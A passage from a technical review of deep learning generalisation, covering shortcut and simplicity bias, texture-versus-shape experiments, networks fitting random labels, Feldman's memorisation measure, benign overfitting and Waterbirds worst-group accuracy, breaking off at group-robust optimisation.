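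The network has two layers of weights and uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a batch of examples at each step. Every batch is new, rather than drawn from a stored training set. The proof assumes small starting weights, large batches and a suitable learning rate and network width. Its most restrictive assumption is that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer, so exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare.

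Training then goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each unit's weight on the third number comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight. From then on, growth in one helps the other to grow.
2. The weights on the third number grow exponentially. The weights that encode XOR can grow at a similar percentage rate, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of this phase the network's answer is almost always the third number.
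3. For most of the training period, typical examples have large margins and the shortcut's growth slows down. The gradient that could build up the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as the shortcut grows, so these weights stay small.

LaBonte and Muthukumar compare this with training on XOR alone, where earlier work had established roughly how many steps are enough to learn it. When the shortcut is present, a network trained for about that many steps is right on nearly all examples that follow the shortcut and wrong on nearly all exceptions. If 1% of examples were exceptions, it would score about 99% on a held-out test without having learned XOR.

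The proof requires exceptions to be rare because a network's mistakes produce large gradients. If typical examples have a margin of 4 and exceptions a margin of $-4$, a typical example has a gradient weight of 0.018 and an exception 0.982. Once exceptions make up more than about 1.8% of the data, they influence the shortcut more than all the other examples combined, and the weights on the third number start to shrink. The network may then learn XOR.

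For a fixed share of exceptions, the paper offers simulations and an idealised analysis of one unit. In simulations with a large enough share, some units eventually learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. In the idealised analysis, the XOR weight starts small and grows at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. Rarer exceptions therefore mean a longer wait before the intended rule takes over. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the full analysis of this case open. The theorem also does not cover networks with more layers, training sets that the network passes through many times, or any pair of features other than this one. It proves that SGD can suppress a learnable rule, but a ResNet trained on photographs is well outside its assumptions.

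### How well a cue predicts and how easily a network extracts it

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core cue and a shortcut cue and varied both properties independently. They could make the shortcut more available by amplifying it, or the core cue less available by passing it through extra nonlinear transformations.

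A network should make some use of any cue that helps to predict the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, and counted only the extra reliance on the shortcut as bias. In one experiment the core cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did, and the excess was greater in deeper networks. A ResNet-18 behaved similarly on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the circle was larger, the network gave the circle's colour too much weight even if the square's colour was more predictive.

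The simplified case in the first section compared only the errors of finished rules, so the model used the shortcut exactly when it was the more reliable cue. Hermann and colleagues show that gradient descent can lead a model to rely on a shortcut with a higher error than the alternative, if the shortcut is available enough.

They found little bias in linear models, although the two-weight model above is linear and does favour the stronger signal. The results differ because both cues in the two-weight model are perfect, so it relies more on the one it learns faster. When the cues are noisy, the data determine the weights, and a linear model can make up for a weak signal with a large weight.

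For wide two-layer ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derive how a cue's amplification trades off against its reliability. Let $a$ be the amplification and $\mu$ the distance, in standard deviations, from the centre of each class to the boundary between the classes. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$. A cue that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.04$, so the less reliable cue would dominate if its signal were more than about 1.24 times as strong. A cue that is right only 60% of the time would need a signal about five times as strong as the 90% cue's. The derivation gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a trained network.

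Outside such controlled data, the two properties are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures how available a shortcut is and finds that this measure rises as the shortcut agrees more closely with the label. The measure can also miss a shortcut if the network learns another one first.

### From artificial data to photographs

Most of the evidence for simplicity bias comes from data that researchers built to test for it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that earlier studies used partly artificial images because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one and prove the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely.

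The effects are likely to be weaker in ordinary photographs. The joined images contain two cues in separate places, and one of them only requires a network to tell two easy digits apart on a blank background. In a photograph the cues overlap, and several may be about equally easy to extract. That would fit the results for the fifty ResNets, which had different weaknesses depending on their seeds.

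Some of the pattern carries over. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to tell water birds from land birds in photographs where the background often matched the bird. The networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. When the team made the background less available, by shrinking it or removing its colour, the networks got better at recognising birds whose background did not match. This is more direct evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because changing the cue's availability changed how much the networks relied on it. The remedy for gradient starvation also worked on real faces, although the improvement does not prove that starvation caused the original failure.

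Simplicity bias could also matter where no shortcut is present. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network may do worse on one group than another because that group's examples are harder for it to learn, even if the training data are balanced.

### Texture and shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and others published the best-known claim about which cues networks use in natural images, that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. They used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and asked people and networks to name the object. People mostly answered by shape, and convolutional networks by texture. Many later papers on shortcuts, including Hermann and colleagues' paper, cite this as an established example.

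Follow-up work narrowed the claim. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examined how data augmentation, training procedure, architecture and task affect texture bias. It found that architectures with better ImageNet scores generally had less of it. The paper also distinguished between the shape information a network represents and how much that information affects its answer. A network may represent an object's shape and still classify the object by texture.

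*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original experiment. The software spread the texture across the background as well as the object, so networks had more texture than shape to work with. It also carried over colours and pieces of outline with the texture. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A forced choice between two cues shows which one dominates when they conflict, but a network could still depend heavily on the other in ordinary images.

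Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a coarse grid for overall shape and a fine one for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after the texture filter, 83% after the coarse shuffle and only 28% after the fine one. People kept 76% after the fine shuffle. On this evidence, the network depended mainly on local shape.

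The comparison is uneven because the filter left about half of the texture in place by the team's own measure, while the fine shuffle removed more than 80% of the shape information. A filter as severe as the shuffle might have reduced the network's accuracy more. The team also chose mostly images that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence. The study gives good reason to doubt a general preference for texture, but it doesn't show that texture is unimportant. Both experiments still suggest that older convolutional networks use small-scale detail more than people do.

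A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the fine shuffle, compared with 28% for one with basic training. Burgert and colleagues suggest that stronger data augmentation, regularisation and longer training may have led the network to use a wider range of cues. Networks for medical images depended most on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than the others did.

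## Networks trained on random labels

The networks in the previous section always had at least one cue that predicted the label. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested what networks do without one. They gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random. A photograph of a horse might now be labelled "ship", and nobody could predict that from the other 49,999 labels. The team kept the training settings they had used for the true labels, but in the runs described below they switched off regularisation, a group of techniques meant to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

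| Network | Weights | True labels, training accuracy | True labels, held-out accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
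| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

All four networks fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly. Their error on held-out photographs rose to about 90%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. Small Inception made no mistakes on its training photographs with either set of labels, so zero training error is no evidence that a network has learned a rule. The loss took longer to start falling with random labels, but the total training time grew only by a small constant factor.

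### Noise images, partly wrong labels and ImageNet

The team also shuffled the pixels of each image into a different random order and, in a separate test, replaced the images with random noise. Small Inception fitted both sets, and started to do so sooner than with real images and random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from one another than two photographs of horses do, which makes it easier to attach an arbitrary label to each.

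In a third set of runs, only some of the labels were random. Training error stayed at zero while held-out error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. Evidently, a network can learn a rule from the correct labels and memorise the random ones in the same run.

ImageNet is a harder test, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, and its held-out accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The team had not tuned any settings for the random labels.

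Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation can improve accuracy on new data but is unlikely to be the main reason that networks generalise. With true labels on ImageNet, Inception scored 77.8% on held-out images when they used data augmentation, dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). It scored 73.0% with data augmentation alone and 59.8% with none of the three, which is still far above chance. When they randomised the labels, Inception fitted 91.2% of them despite dropout and weight decay. The one exception on CIFAR-10 was AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels once they added weight decay.

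### Why capacity cannot explain generalisation

These results are a problem for the classical explanation of why a trained model works on new data. That explanation relies on capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of functions can fit any set of labels. Let $\mathcal{F}$ again contain every function the network can compute. If its capacity is finite, then for a large enough training set

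$$\Pr\Big[\,\big|\hat{R}_{\text{train}}(f) - R(f)\big| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } f \in \mathcal{F}\,\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ shrinks with more training data and grows with capacity. The guarantee covers every possible source of data, so it has to cover random labels too. There small Inception had a training error of 0 and a true error of about 90%, so $\varepsilon$ can hardly be smaller than 0.9. For the same network trained on true labels, the guarantee then promises an error of at most 90%, when the measured error was about 14%. It is correct but useless. (The held-out bound in the first section is unaffected.)

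One reply is that gradient descent may reach only a small part of $\mathcal{F}$, and that this part has low capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the random-label results rule this out as well, because gradient descent with its usual settings reached functions that fit the random labels.

Even a fairly small network has this much capacity. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct examples of $d$ numbers each. Their construction uses a weighted sum of the inputs to give each example its own position on a line, then places one unit's threshold just before each position. A unit outputs zero for everything to the left of its threshold, so one can choose the output weights from left to right, each correcting the answer for one example without changing the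 earlier answers. For examples at positions 1, 2 and 3 and thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the labels 1, 0 and 1 need output weights of 2, −6 and 10. For CIFAR-10, which the team cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the formula gives 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the table has about twelve times as many.

### Shared patterns before exceptions

A network that can memorise its whole training set does not necessarily do so when the data are real. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a fully connected network for one pass through the data, repeating this with 100 different seeds. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise images, how often it got each example right varied only about as much as chance would produce. Real examples therefore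 differ in how well they fit the patterns a network learns first.

When between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 were replaced with random ones, networks learned the general patterns before the noise. Their accuracy on held-out data peaked before they had fitted most of their training labels, and fell as they fitted the rest.

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this order to the way gradients add up. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cows, 900 labelled "cow" and 100 labelled "camel". On a feature that all the cows share, 900 photographs push the weights towards "cow" and 100 towards "camel", for a net push of 800 towards "cow". A detail found in only one photograph gets a push of one. If half the labels were "camel", the pushes on the shared feature would cancel, and the network could fit the photographs only through their individual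 details.

Later in training, the correctly labelled examples contribute less to the gradient as the network assigns their labels higher probabilities, so most of the gradient comes from the mislabelled ones. Stopping early can therefore help. The Inception network trained on ImageNet without regularisation peaked at 63.2% test accuracy and finished at 59.8%. However, Zhang and colleagues used the test data to find that peak, and they saw no such benefit on CIFAR-10.

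Arpit and colleagues also found that some regularisers, especially dropout, made it harder for a network to fit random labels but did not lower its accuracy on real data. They take this to mean that networks do not fit real data by brute-force memorisation. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) concludes from the same results that these networks must have memorised much of their real training data, because nearly all of them fitted it almost perfectly but scored at most 78% on held-out data.

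### A measure of memorisation

Part of the disagreement is about the word. Arpit and colleagues used "memorisation" for whatever networks do when they train on noise. Feldman defines it for a single training example. Let $S$ be the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$, and $A$ the training procedure, which returns a different function $h$ for different seeds. Then

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

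The first term is the probability that the model gives the example its label after training on it. The second is the same probability when the example was left out. Suppose that a developer trains 100 networks with a photograph and 100 without it, and does this for three photographs of cows:

| Photograph | Label in the data | Networks that give this label, trained with it | Networks that give this label, trained without it | Memorisation |
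|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a pasture | Cow | 100 | 98 | 0.02 |
| Cow behind a fence at night | Cow | 98 | 13 | 0.85 |
| Cow in a pasture | Camel | 97 | 1 | 0.96 |

The first photograph is easy to label from the rest of the data, so the networks did not need to memorise it. They memorised the other two. The score does not show which of these is a useful rare example and which is a mistake.

The mean memorisation score, averaged over training sets, equals the expected gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new data. For small Inception, this gap is about 0.9 with random labels and 0.14 with true ones. By this measure, standard training on clean photographs still involves a fair amount of memorisation.

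### Rare examples and the long tail

Feldman argues that a learner often has to memorise to reach the best possible accuracy. His model divides each class into subtypes, such as a species of bird seen from a particular angle. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. He also assumes that a learner often can't label a subtype correctly before seeing an example of it.

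Some subtypes will then appear exactly once in a training set of $n$ examples. If such a subtype is extremely rare, memorising its one example gains almost nothing. But if it makes up around $1/n$ of the source, more examples of it will probably turn up in use, and memorising the first one helps with those. A single example does not reveal which kind of subtype it came from. The expected benefit depends on the average frequency $\alpha$ of a subtype, given that it appeared once:

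$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

Suppose there are 100 subtypes of frequency $0.01/n$ for every one of frequency $1/n$. About 73% of the subtypes that appear once are then of the rarer kind, but the average frequency of those that appear once is still $0.27 \times 1/n + 0.73 \times 0.01/n$, or about $0.28/n$. With $n = 10{,}000$ training examples, 1,000 of which are one-offs, a model that got all the one-off subtypes wrong would have about 2.8 points more error than one that memorised them. Most of what the second model memorised would be useless, but it has no way to separate out the useful part.

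Feldman gives a more realistic case with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, in which the $i$-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their subtype, and each of these that the model gets wrong adds about $0.47/n$ to its error, where $n$ is the number of examples. With ten classes, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so failing to memorise these examples adds about $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9$, or 7 percentage points, to a best possible error of about 15%.

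The argument partly extends to wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its subtype and its label is more likely right than wrong, the learner should memorise it, even though this will sometimes mean memorising a mistake. If the subtype has many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising a wrong one can do harm.

If the theory is right, limiting memorisation should reduce accuracy, particularly for rare groups. This can be tested with differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can affect the model. Feldman cites networks that scored 99.2% on MNIST without differential privacy and 98% with it. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the scores were 92.8% without it and 82.7% with it. Other studies he cites found larger losses in accuracy for less well represented groups.

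### How much accuracy memorised examples add

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet, each using a random 70% of the data. For every example, they could then compare the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. This required far fewer training runs than leaving out 50,000 examples one at a time, which would have taken millions.

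On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered held-out accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. So these examples contributed slightly more to accuracy than average, although many were mislabelled or ambiguous.

In a second experiment, the team paired individual memorised training images with the test images they helped the network classify. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended strongly on just one training image. When the team retrained the network without the training images in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Those 888 images accounted for nearly all of the overall drop, much as the theory predicts.

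Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the benchmarks. When a training image had a very strong effect on a test image, the two were almost always near-duplicates or pictures from the same set of photographs. CIFAR-100 has many such pairs. More than 80% of the effects were weaker, and in most of those pairs the images looked very similar but came from different sets.

Later evidence is mixed. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) studied networks that learn from images without labels, and also found that removing the most memorised images did more harm than removing random ones. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) estimated how much each ImageNet example affects the model's answer for that same example, and found that removing the lowest-scoring examples did more harm than removing the highest-scoring ones. *Random Label Prediction Heads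 for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured memorisation by how well a network can predict random labels for its training images, and found no correlation with Feldman's scores. The paper attributes this to Feldman's score partly measuring how hard an example is to infer from the others, which is a matter of generalisation. These experiments may therefore not all measure the same thing.

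The long-tail model is also very simple. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports supporting results from language tasks but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorising rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them.

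### Double descent and benign overfitting

In the classical picture, held-out error first falls as models get larger, because they can represent better rules, and then rises as they begin to fit noise. In 2019, Belkin, Hsu and others reported that error can then fall a second time, a pattern called double descent. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, error rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows further, and can end lower than before. A possible reason is that a model at the threshold has very few ways to fit every example, and these may involve sharp bends around the mislabelled ones. A larger model has more ways to fit the same data, some of them smoother. Other researchers argue that a better measure of capacity restores the classical curve for several of the methods in the 2019 study, but they do not address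 deep learning.

A model can also fit wrong labels without losing much accuracy on new data. Researchers call this benign overfitting or benign interpolation. In the linear models that Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin analysed, the learned function is the sum of a simple part that makes the useful predictions and a spiky part that fits the remaining errors in the training data.

A small example shows how this works. Each of 100 training examples has one shared input, equal to its true class of $+1$ or $-1$, and one private input, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Ten examples have the wrong label. Many sets of weights fit all 100 labels exactly. Zhang and colleagues show that in linear models, gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. With $r$ right labels and $q$ wrong ones, that solution gives the shared input the weight

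$$w = \frac{r-q}{r+q+1},$$

which here is $80/101$, or about 0.79. For a mislabelled example of class $+1$, the private input has a weight of about $-1.79$, which brings the total to the wrong label of $-1$. A new example has none of the private inputs, so the model returns 0.79 times its true class. It is right every time, although it has memorised ten errors. If the labels are random and split evenly, $w$ is zero, and the same model fits all 100 labels through private inputs and has no useful answer for a new example.

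The example also shows when memorisation stops being harmless:

- A new example must not look too much like a memorised mistake. One of class $+1$ that shared the private input of a mislabelled example would get $0.79 - 1.79 = -1$, the wrong answer. In the words of the blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, benign overfitting "causes distortions only locally".
- The wrong labels must be few enough. As $q$ grows the shared weight shrinks, and with noisy inputs a small weight means more errors. The networks in Arpit and colleagues' experiments, with 20% or more of their labels random, did get worse as they fitted the noise.
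- The shared input has to be one that still works in use. If it is the ground in a photograph and the ten examples are correctly labelled exceptions, memorising them lets the model keep the shortcut, as some of the bird classifiers in the next section do.

In real networks, the two parts are less clearly separated. Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on all of CIFAR-100. They found 38 training images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network, so most of the memorisation was in the earlier layers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems. Removing the intermediate results that the models needed for correct answers also made them much worse at reproducing the memorised wrong ones.

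### Simplicity as an explanation

A common proposal for what, other than capacity, explains why networks generalise from true labels is that many functions fit the training data, training tends to find a simple one, and simple functions do better on new data. The linear example fits this proposal because gradient descent found the solution with the smallest weights. Others measure simplicity by smoothness, or by the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Supporters often present the idea as a form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation of the evidence.

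Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the last step lacks support. The classical theorem concerns the simplicity of a whole class of functions. If a class has too little capacity to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit is evidence of low error on new data, even if every function in the class is complicated. The newer proposals concern the simplicity of one function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking this to low error. Error bounds exist for single compressible models, but they are tight only assuming that the data suit the chosen form of compression.

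A function's simplicity also depends on how it is described, because a function with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. Counting parameters does not solve this, since the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter but infinite capacity as a class. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with using the size of the weights to measure simplicity. On MNIST, the smallest-weight solution for raw pixels had a norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of about 220 and an error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet filter raised the norm to 390 and lowered the error to 0.6%.

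Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping. Another is to assume that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A third is to justify the preference for simplicity one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward, for instance, argue that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to find. Teney, Jiang and others argued in 2025 that the simplicity bias of standard networks suits image classification but is inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

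This criticism is about whether a preference for simple functions should lead networks to the right answers. It does not settle whether networks have that preference, though they showed it on the joined images of digits and photographs.

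## Bird classifiers that use the background and memorise the exceptions

Memorisation can let a network keep relying on a shortcut. If the shortcut gives the right answer for most training photographs and the network memorises the rest, it makes no training errors, even though it never learned to rely on the core feature. Much of the research on this uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land, so a network can classify most of the images correctly from the background alone.

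Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or about 1.2%.

### A high average and a weak group

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the group where it did worst was only 60.0%. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) lists the same average for standard training in one setting, but a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, more than 12 points higher.

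Misclassifying 40% of the waterbirds on land lowers average accuracy by only about 0.5 points, and misclassifying all of them would lower it by 1.2. Both figures are for an average that weights each group by its share of the training set, which is how the dataset's creators calculated it, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page. The background matches the type of bird less often in the test set than in training, so an average that counts every test image equally is much lower. That is probably why some later studies report about 84% for standard training on Waterbirds.

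The same pattern appeared on other datasets. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was about as large as in the gradient starvation experiments. On MultiNLI, a language task in which words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, standard training scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. On both datasets and on Waterbirds, the network got at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples right. On Waterbirds, training accuracy was higher than test accuracy by 2.7 points on average and 40 points for the worst group, which suggests that the network had memorised many of the exceptions.

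### How memorised exceptions protect the shortcut

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training images are exceptions, birds on the less usual background. A rule that classifies by background and memorises the 50 exceptions makes no training errors. On new images with the same proportion of exceptions, it is right 95% of the time, but it gets every new exception wrong because it has memorised none of them.

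Bayat and colleagues explain how standard training can end up with such a rule:

1. The background is easier to learn than the bird, so the network learns it first. It soon classifies the 950 ordinary images confidently, and they stop contributing much to the gradient.
2. Most of the gradient now comes from the 50 exceptions. Relying more on the bird would lower their loss, but so would using details found in only one image, such as a particular branch.
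3. If the network fits the exceptions through such details, their loss also approaches zero. No example then produces much of a gradient, and nothing pushes the network to rely on the bird.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of XOR, every batch of examples was new, so the network could not memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. If there were enough of them, they could push it towards the intended rule. When the training set is fixed, the network can memorise the exceptions instead.

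#### A linear model

Bayat and colleagues study this in a model where each input has three parts:

$$x = (x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon).$$

The core feature $x_y$ scatters around the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The spurious feature $x_a$ scatters around $a$, which stands for the background and is also $+1$ or $-1$. The scale $\gamma$ makes the spurious feature stronger and so quicker to learn. The last part, $\epsilon$, contains $d$ random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$, drawn separately for each example and unrelated to the label. In training, $a$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$. In testing, this probability is 0.5, so the background gives no information about the label.

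In the first of two simulations, both with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 5$, the example-specific noise was close to zero. The model learned the background first and was almost perfect on the majority. To fit the minority, it then had to rely more on the core feature. It ended up accurate on new examples from both groups.

In the second case, each example also had its own noise. Training began the same way, but the model then used the noise to fit the minority examples one by one. The training loss reached zero while the model still relied on the background, and it failed on new minority examples.

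#### The theorem

They also state a theorem for a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss and a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The number of examples $n$ goes to infinity, $\lambda$ goes to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $\rho$ is above 0.501. Under these conditions the classifier gets every training example right. Its answers on new examples depend on the noise:

- If $\sigma_\epsilon$ goes to zero, the probability that the answer equals the label $y$ approaches one.
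- If $\sigma_\epsilon$ stays above some fixed level, with $d \gg \log n$ and $\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, the probability that the answer equals the background $a$ approaches one. Here $m = \rho n$ is the expected number of majority examples.

The condition on $d$ makes the noise in different examples nearly perpendicular, so the model can correct one example without disturbing the others. The condition on $\gamma$ ensures that gradient descent learns the background faster than anything else. In the second case the classifier would be right on new examples whose background matches the label and wrong on all the exceptions. For simplicity, the proof sets $x_y$ and $x_a$ exactly equal to $y$ and $a$. The core feature then predicts the label perfectly, but the classifier still relies on the background.

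A small calculation shows the change from one case to the other. Each of the 1,000 images has a core input $y$, a background input $5a$ and a private input of size $s$ that is zero for every other image. As in the previous section's example of benign overfitting, the weights are the ones with the smallest sum of squares that fit every label exactly. The table shows each score multiplied by the correct label, so a positive value means a correct answer.

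| Private input, $s^2$ | Contribution of the bird | Contribution of a matching background | Score of a new ordinary image | Score of a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.89 | −0.53 |

When the private inputs are weak, memorising an exception takes a large weight, so the model can keep its weights smaller by relying on the bird. When they are strong, a small private weight is enough to raise each training exception's score from −0.53 to 1. The model has no such weight for new exceptions, so it gets them wrong.

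The switch happens at $s^2 \approx 221$ with 50 exceptions and at about 474 with 100, because more exceptions mean more private weights. In the model of Bayat and colleagues, $\sigma_\epsilon^2 d$ corresponds to $s^2$. Their condition on $d$ does not involve the number of exceptions, but a linear model with far fewer noise dimensions than exceptions cannot correct each one separately, so it is safest to apply the theorem only to data with many more dimensions than exceptions.

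Example-specific details can also be useful, as they are in benign overfitting. Bayat and colleagues trained a model to fit a curve to values that contained random errors. Without example-specific noise in the inputs, the model had to bend the curve to pass through every wrong value, and it did badly on new data. With a small amount of this noise, the overfitting was benign. With ten times as much, the model learned the true curve only partly.

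### Evidence from trained networks

Bayat and colleagues looked for this pattern in networks trained on Waterbirds. They used a method called TRAK to approximate each training image's memorisation score. The scores were higher for birds on the background less common for their type.

Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, came closer to showing that memorisation causes the failures. They trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA and took 100 images of blond men, the smallest group, and 100 from other groups. For each image, they removed the units that mattered most to its classification, one at a time, until the classification changed. Images of blond men needed fewer removals, and those removals reduced the network's accuracy on the worst group's training images by less. This suggests that a few units stored each image of a blond man. In about 75% of cases, removing the units tied to one blond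 man improved accuracy on the worst group's test images.

They then built a network in which every training image used a set of shared units and a few others assigned to it at random. Worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45% when they kept the assigned units during testing, but was about 80% when they removed those units from the same network.

However, preventing memorisation is not enough. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual value for Waterbirds, which stopped the network from fitting every training image. With standard training, it classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, and its worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Stopping training early instead reduced worst-group test accuracy to 6.7%.

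In these runs the network misclassified the exceptions instead of memorising them. Standard training minimises average loss, and errors on 1.2% of the images add little to the average. The simulated model without noise behaved better because training continued until it fitted the exceptions, which it could only do by using the core feature. A heavy penalty or a short training run can prevent this. Memorisation explains how a network can rely on a shortcut and still reach zero training loss, but averaging the loss over all examples also contributes to the problem.

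### When larger networks make it worse

A larger network can memorise more. In 2020, Sagawa and others reported that making a network larger can increase worst-group error when developers give minority examples extra weight in the loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also cites this result. With standard training, Sagawa's group found that worst-group error was high whatever the network's size. Their simulations and experiments on two image datasets showed that whether greater size hurts depends on how much larger the majority groups are than the minority groups and how clear a signal the shortcut provides.

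They analysed a linear case and traced the effect to an inductive bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. Suppose the bird is too blurred to recognise in 80 of the 1,000 images. A network that relies on the bird has to memorise those 80 images, while one that relies on the background has to memorise only the 50 exceptions. If the network can memorise either set, this bias favours relying on the background.

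Giving the exceptions extra weight helps a small network that cannot memorise them. If each exception counts 19 times, the 50 exceptions count as much as the other 950 images. The background rule then has a weighted error of 50% and the bird rule an error of about 8%, so training favours the bird rule. A large network can reach zero loss with either rule by memorising the images that rule gets wrong, and changing the weights leaves that loss at zero.

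If the developer instead discards 900 ordinary images, leaving 50 ordinary images and the 50 exceptions, the background rule still leaves 50 images to memorise, but the bird rule leaves only about eight. In the 2020 experiments, large networks reached low minority error when the team discarded part of the majority, although giving the minority extra weight had failed. The drawback is that the developer loses most of the training set.

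### Optimising for the worst group

Group-robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \hat{R}_g(f),$$

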